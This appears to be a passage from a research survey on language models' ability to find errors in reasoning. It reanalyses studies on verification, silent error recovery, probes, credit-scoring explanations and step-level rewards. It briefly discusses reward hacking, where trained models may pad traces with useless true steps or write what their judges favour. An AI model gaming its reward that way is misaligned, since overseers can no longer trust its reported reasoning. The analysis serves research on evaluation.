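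According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), checking accuracy rises steadily with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but not on easy or hard ones. Most models can solve the easy problems, so whether they notice an error depends on other differences between them. On very hard problems, a somewhat better solver may still understand too little to check the solution.

*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes individual problems that a model got wrong even though it correctly judged someone else's solution to be free of errors, and others that it solved correctly but for which it named the wrong step as the first error in the solution it was assessing. In one of the latter cases, the critique described the mistake correctly and was marked wrong only because the benchmark's label was on a different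 step.

Recognising a sound solution is weak evidence of understanding, because a critic that approves everything would do it too. The same problem affects a comparison in *Hard2Verify* (2025), in which three models wrote solutions to competition problems and then checked their own steps. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and the paper concludes that checking tends to be easier than solving. But a model that gets 60 percent of its steps right would also get 60 percent of its judgments right by approving every step. The comparison therefore shows only that the models beat the low standard of approving everything.

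These are all correlations. Larger size or better training may improve both solving and checking, without one causing the other. The strongest evidence that failures of critique are not always due to an inability to solve the problem comes from Sun and colleagues, whose models solved nearly every problem and still approved many bad solutions. That inability may still explain failures on olympiad proofs.

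The natural remedy is to give the critic a reference solution. Claude Opus 5.5 had one when it did well on ProcessBench, but that result alone doesn't show how much the reference helped. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that, for short factual answers, judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers. Judges that rely only on a reference give low scores to right answers missing from it. A critic of reasoning could similarly reject a valid proof because it uses a different method. Credit decisions usually have no reference, because people can defend different verdicts on the same profile.

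### Do models notice errors that they don't report?

Models may sometimes fail at critique even after detecting the error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one case, the mistake led to a conclusion of $20 in the reasoning, but the model then gave the correct answer of $18 without mentioning a correction.

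Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family did this on 55 to 78 percent of school problems and openly corrected the mistake on fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B openly corrected itself far more often. The models might have remembered the answers, or ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again, but Phan and colleagues found the same pattern with newly written problems and when they hid the question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from.

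Silent recovery is much rarer when the mistake is the model's own. On the original school problems, only 5 to 11 percent of the traces with a wrong conclusion still reached the right answer. This may be because models make their own mistakes mainly on problems that are hard for them, whereas an inserted mistake can appear in a problem the model would otherwise solve. Silent recovery may therefore be of little help with the errors a critic has to handle in practice.

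Phan and colleagues then averaged the model's activations during silent recoveries and subtracted the average for ordinary correct runs. The words most closely associated with the difference included "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly". Adding the difference to the activations while models looked for errors raised the detection rate on ProcessBench by about five percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Because this experiment changes the activations, it is better evidence than a probe that the difference affects error detection. In a few cases, adding the difference also made models reject more correct solutions, but their F1 still tended to rise.

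Sun and colleagues found further evidence of unreported errors by training a probe on all their solutions, including the flawed ones that the models had accepted. The table compares how often each model rejected a flawed solution with how often the probe detected the flaw from the model's activations.

| Model | Shuffled steps: rejected | Shuffled steps: recognised by probe | Missing premise: rejected | Missing premise: recognised by probe |
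|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 23% | 84% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17% | 84% | 63% | 68% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 93% | 73% | 78% |

When a premise was missing, the probe did little better than the model's verdict, so the model had probably failed to notice the gap. When steps were shuffled, the activations clearly contained information about the disorder, but the model often accepted the solution, perhaps because it didn't consider the order important. GPT-5.4 wrote that the order of one shuffled solution was "not ideal" but that there was no real logical flaw. The short prompt for the open models also told them to reject gaps, invalid steps and invented premises, but didn't mention order. Defining errors more clearly might therefore fix many of the shuffled cases, but it wouldn't help a critic that never noticed a missing premise.

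*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) suggests that a critic may lean towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes its check. When the critic was too lenient, it tended to repeat the faulty calculation instead of redoing it, and when it was too strict, it treated matters of style as reasoning errors. The paper hypothesizes that the model's activations at the blank line before each check already encode the verdict. If so, asking for a longer check may only produce a longer justification, unless the critic has to recalculate the step before it sees the original result.

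## Does finding errors in the reasoning lead to better answers?

Finding errors in a trace could improve answers in two ways. If traces with errors usually end in wrong answers, an error is a reason to distrust the answer. The model can also receive the errors as feedback on a single response or as part of the reward during training.

### Flawed reasoning and wrong answers

GRACE's faulty traces still reached the right answer 49.5 percent of the time. To know whether a faulty step is a useful warning of a wrong answer, we also need to know how often traces without one are right. If 95 percent of those are right, a faulty step is a strong warning, but if only half are, it doesn't help predict whether the answer is right.

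*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) also examines the reasoning behind right answers. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave flawed reasoning for 50 to 69 percent of their right answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In the paper's opening example, a model asked for 15 percent of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, but still reaches the right answer, 12, because it also gets the multiplication wrong (80 × 0.2 is 16).

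The rates come from automatic scoring by three language models, which mark each step 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong). A trace counts as flawed if its average mark is below 0.8. If one step is wrong and the rest are correct, a four-step trace scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, but a five-step trace scores 0.80 and does not. The reported agreement (a kappa of 0.657) is between the model judges, so it doesn't show that people would agree with them. The appendix also describes a different procedure, in which other judges answer only yes or no for each step.

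Such judges can be too lenient as well as too strict. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), researchers inserted a wrong number in the middle of mathematical solutions and left the correct answer unchanged. Three judges still accepted 92 to 98 percent of the solutions, about as many as before the change.

Better evidence comes from Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 hard physics questions, and the researchers labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. The labels combine annotations by physicists with a debate between language models, and the lead author settled disagreements.

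| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the trace | 24 | 83 |
| No error in the trace | 130 | 0 |

The zero was partly inevitable, because a full derivation with a wrong answer must contain a false statement somewhere. The 24 errors that did no harm are more informative. Eight were in approaches that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical slips too small to change the answer. Only two were in the argument that the answer depended on. One of these concerned whether a mute raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency of a violin. The model correctly said that the mute lowers the frequency, but it gave the fall in amplitude as the reason, when the actual reason is the added mass.

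A strong critic can use this link to warn that an answer may be wrong. Without seeing the reference answers, Claude Fable 5 flagged about 83 percent of the traces with wrong answers and 4 percent of the error-free ones. By these figures, roughly five in six flagged traces had a wrong answer, compared with about one in ten unflagged traces.

The link also appears in small models that answer questions from documents. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, had a larger model check every sentence of the reasoning against the source. For a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, 41 percent of sentences in traces with wrong answers were unsupported by the source, compared with 21 percent in traces with right answers. For a Qwen model of similar size, the figures were 20 and 8 percent. Hard questions may lead to both unsupported sentences and wrong answers,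 so this doesn't show that the unsupported sentences caused the wrong answers, but they can still be a warning that the answer is wrong.

### The claimed link in the credit data

Yuan and colleagues wanted the same kind of warning for credit decisions. Their test doesn't measure the relationship between errors in the explanations and wrong verdicts, though in March 2025 they reported that relationship as statistically significant, with p-values as low as 10⁻²⁰.

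They tested good and bad applicants separately, 50 at a time. Each group of 50 falls into four cells, depending on whether the explanation contains an error and whether the verdict is right. A test of independence asks whether verdicts are wrong equally often with and without an error, and for a two-by-two table it has one degree of freedom. The published p-values instead fit a test with three degrees of freedom, which asks whether all four cells are equally full, with 12.5 applicants in each. Its statistic is

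χ² = (sum of the four squared counts) / 12.5 − 50

This test gives a tiny p-value whenever errors are rare or most verdicts are right. For example, all 50 of Gemma's verdicts on good applicants were right, and 8 of the explanations contained a factual error. The statistic is therefore (8² + 42²) / 12.5 − 50 = 96.24, which matches the published value and has the lowest p-value of all. But because no verdict in this group was wrong, these results can't show whether factual errors predict wrong verdicts.

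The published statistics are enough to work out the counts behind them:

| Model | Wrong verdicts with a factual error | Wrong verdicts without one | Correlation | p-value for independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 of 18 (33%) | 23 of 82 (28%) | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 33 of 76 (43%) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 13 of 24 (54%) | 36 of 76 (47%) | 0.06 | 0.56 |

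These counts reproduce the correlations that the team later published in *Empowering Small Language Models with Factual Hallucination-Aware Reasoning for Financial Classification* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents them as evidence of a positive relationship but gives no significance test. The correlations for Llama and Phi are indistinguishable from zero.

Gemma's higher correlation comes from pooling good and bad applicants. It approved all 50 good applicants and 49 of the 50 bad ones, so all its wrong verdicts were on bad applicants. Its explanations contained factual errors twice as often for bad applicants (16 cases) as for good ones (8). Among the bad applicants alone, factual errors had almost no relation to whether the verdict was wrong. The verdict was wrong in all 16 cases with a factual error and in 33 of the 34 without one.

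Causal errors are no better at predicting wrong verdicts. Gemma's verdicts were wrong in 50 percent of the cases with a causal error and 48 percent of those without. Phi's were wrong in 43 percent of the cases with a causal error and 58 percent of those without, which is the opposite of the claimed direction. (The Phi calculation uses a published p-value that doesn't match the statistic reported with it.) For Llama, the published statistic fits two sets of counts that point in opposite directions.

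The contrast with physics isn't surprising, because a physics answer follows from the derivation, whereas the credit models gave their verdicts before their reasons. A model can also get half of the balanced credit cases right by always giving the same verdict. And it can reason soundly about a profile but still predict the wrong outcome, since some people with poor records repay their loans.

The applicant profiles may also be wrong. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, reports severe errors in the original's coding information, which explains what each recorded value means. A model could therefore reason correctly from a false description of the applicant.

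### Giving the errors back to the model

The 2026 credit paper also tests whether feedback on factual errors improves the verdicts. Each of the three small models gave a verdict and reasons. It then received a list of the factual errors in its response and was told to improve the verdict and the reasons. The list came from the human annotations, from one of three fine-tuned encoders, or from the model itself, which answered a yes-or-no question about each point. The feedback didn't cover causal errors.

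The table shows each model's F1 for identifying good applicants and how many of the 50 bad applicants it approved. The counts follow from the published F1 scores and costs.

| Source of feedback | Llama: F1 | Llama: bad applicants approved | Gemma: F1 | Gemma: bad applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 26 | 67.1 | 49 |
| Human annotations | 80.7 | 21 | 68.5 | 46 |
| RoBERTa | 80.7 | 21 | 69.0 | 45 |
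| DeBERTa | 79.7 | 21 | 69.0 | 45 |
| BART | 79.0 | 22 | 69.4 | 44 |
| The model itself | 76.4 | 26 | 67.6 | 48 |

Phi's F1 stayed at 67.1 with every kind of feedback. Approving every applicant would give an F1 of 66.7, so Phi and Gemma were hardly distinguishing between applicants even before the feedback.

Human feedback reduced Llama's wrong verdicts from 29 to 23, with five fewer bad applicants approved and one fewer good applicant refused. This gain is small, but it may be as large as this feedback could produce. Before feedback, six wrong verdicts came with a factual error, and these were also five approvals and one refusal. The other 23 had no factual error to report. If only the responses with errors got a second round, Llama corrected all six wrong verdicts and kept the 12 right verdicts that had come with errors. Six changes in the right direction and none in the wrong one would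 happen by chance about 3 percent of the time, so the effect is probably real, though it rests on very few cases.

Gemma changed only 3 of its 16 wrong verdicts that came with factual errors. It improved slightly more with the encoders' feedback than with the human annotations the encoders had learned from. The difference is only one or two applicants, but it suggests that the content of the feedback may matter little. Because Gemma approves nearly everyone, any criticism that makes it more hesitant to approve will correct some verdicts. A control that listed randomly chosen points as errors would test this, but the experiment doesn't include one.

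Phi changed none of its 13 wrong verdicts whose reasoning contained factual errors. Larger experiments have found similar results. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models received feedback from a second model that had access to nearly complete reference answers, but their accuracy still levelled off below what such feedback should allow. The paper attributes most of the remaining errors to the models' failure to use the feedback rather than to poor feedback.

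Llama failed to benefit from its own feedback in large part because it was poor at detecting errors. In the earlier study, the untuned model caught almost no factual errors when asked the same yes-or-no question. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama to detect the errors and gave its feedback to the original, F1 rose to 78.3.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also found that outside help matters most for small models. On naturally occurring examples, a small model fixed the issue in 26 percent of cases without feedback and 53 percent with it, while a large model fixed it in 70 percent without feedback and 89 percent with it. This comparison favours feedback, because success means fixing the issue that the feedback names.

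In Advani's experiments, asking small models to criticise themselves usually lowered their reasoning score slightly. Supplying relevant source material raised the score, but for mathematics this material was a breakdown of the correct solution, so the improvement there is unsurprising.

### Reversed costs

The credit papers also score verdicts by cost, and they appear to have the weights backwards. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) assigns a cost of 5 to approving a bad applicant and 1 to refusing a good one. Yuan and colleagues define a good applicant as the positive case but assign the cost of 5 to a false negative, which is a good applicant refused. This contradicts their own statement that false positives have the greater consequences.

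With the documented weights, human feedback lowers Llama's cost from 133 to 107, instead of from 41 to 31. The feedback still helps, but refusing all 100 applicants would give a cost of only 50.

The correction matters more for a second experiment, in which each model looked for errors in its whole explanation at once. Gemma's F1 fell from 67.1 to 22.2. Its published cost rose from 49 to 221, but with the documented weights it falls from 245 to 73. Both measures changed because Gemma went from approving nearly everyone to refusing 43 good applicants and 44 bad ones. They don't show that its judgment changed much, because it judged 51 of the 100 applicants correctly both times.

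Llama got worse, refusing 38 good applicants instead of 3 and still approving 26 bad ones. Further rounds of self-criticism made the scores swing up and down, often from a strong round to a weak one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models criticise good reasoning too harshly. Gemma's results could also be explained more simply, if models told to look for errors tend to reverse their verdicts.

The researchers didn't annotate the second explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether they were better than the first. A bank that adopted this method could get a better verdict but also new factual errors in the explanation.

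### Rewarding sound steps during training

Unlike feedback on a single response, training can change how a model reasons in general. Pham and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning on GRACE's four source datasets. The model wrote several responses to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. One version rewarded only the answer's word overlap with the correct answer. The other also rewarded the share of reasoning steps that a 4-billion-parameter critic, tuned on GRACE's training set, judged faithful to the source.

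| Model | Reward | Exam questions, F1 | Wikipedia questions, F1 | Faithfulness, Qwen judge | Faithfulness, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | No training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| | Answer | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | No training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| | Answer | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| | Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
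| Qwen3-8B | No training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| | Answer | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Adding the step reward improved every score for every model. On the Wikipedia questions, most of the gain in accuracy came from rewarding the answer, and the step reward added 1.0 to 3.3 points. On the exam questions, the step reward added 0.4 to 2.5 points. Differences this small could vary from one training run to the next, but all six were improvements. The answer reward alone made the reasoning of the smallest and largest models less faithful, which is a good reason to reward steps even where accuracy hardly changes.

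The accuracy scores are more trustworthy than the faithfulness scores because they come from comparison with known answers. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, measured faithfulness, and judges from the same two families had labelled the data that the critic learned from. Training may therefore have taught the models to write what these judges tend to favour, as well as to reason more faithfully. People would have to label a sample of the new traces to separate the two effects.

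A model can also raise its share of faithful steps by adding true but useless ones, such as a sentence repeated from the source. Nie and colleagues had this problem in a similar experiment, where a small classifier compared each sentence of the reasoning with the source. They added a penalty for sentences that closely resemble earlier ones. GRACE's reward has no such penalty, so part of its gain in faithfulness could come from such steps.

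Their method, FaithRL, raised the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average F1 on five question sets from 44.9 to 62.3. Rewarding only the answer lowered it to 38.7, which suggests that the comparison run was poorly tuned. The comparison is more believable for Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 69.3 before training, 69.9 with the answer reward and 73.7 with FaithRL. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, describe a different method with the same name, which also penalises unsupported steps. It reduced hallucinations and maintained or improved accuracy.

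Nie and colleagues also tested whether an unsupported step matters when the answer is right. They took such steps from traces with right answers and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about them. The two small models gave unsupported answers to 59 and 49 percent of these questions. The researchers kept the most damaging of five candidate questions each time, so these rates overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use. Still, a misreading that doesn't harm the answer to one question can clearly lead to an unsupported answer to another.

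Much of FaithRL's benefit came from using the location of the error. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, the system cuts the trace just before it and has the model write a new continuation. Training then compares the new continuation with the original. Without this restart, the DeepSeek model's F1 was 54.3 instead of 62.3, and the share of answers that the source supported was 67 percent instead of 80, barely above the 66 percent before training.
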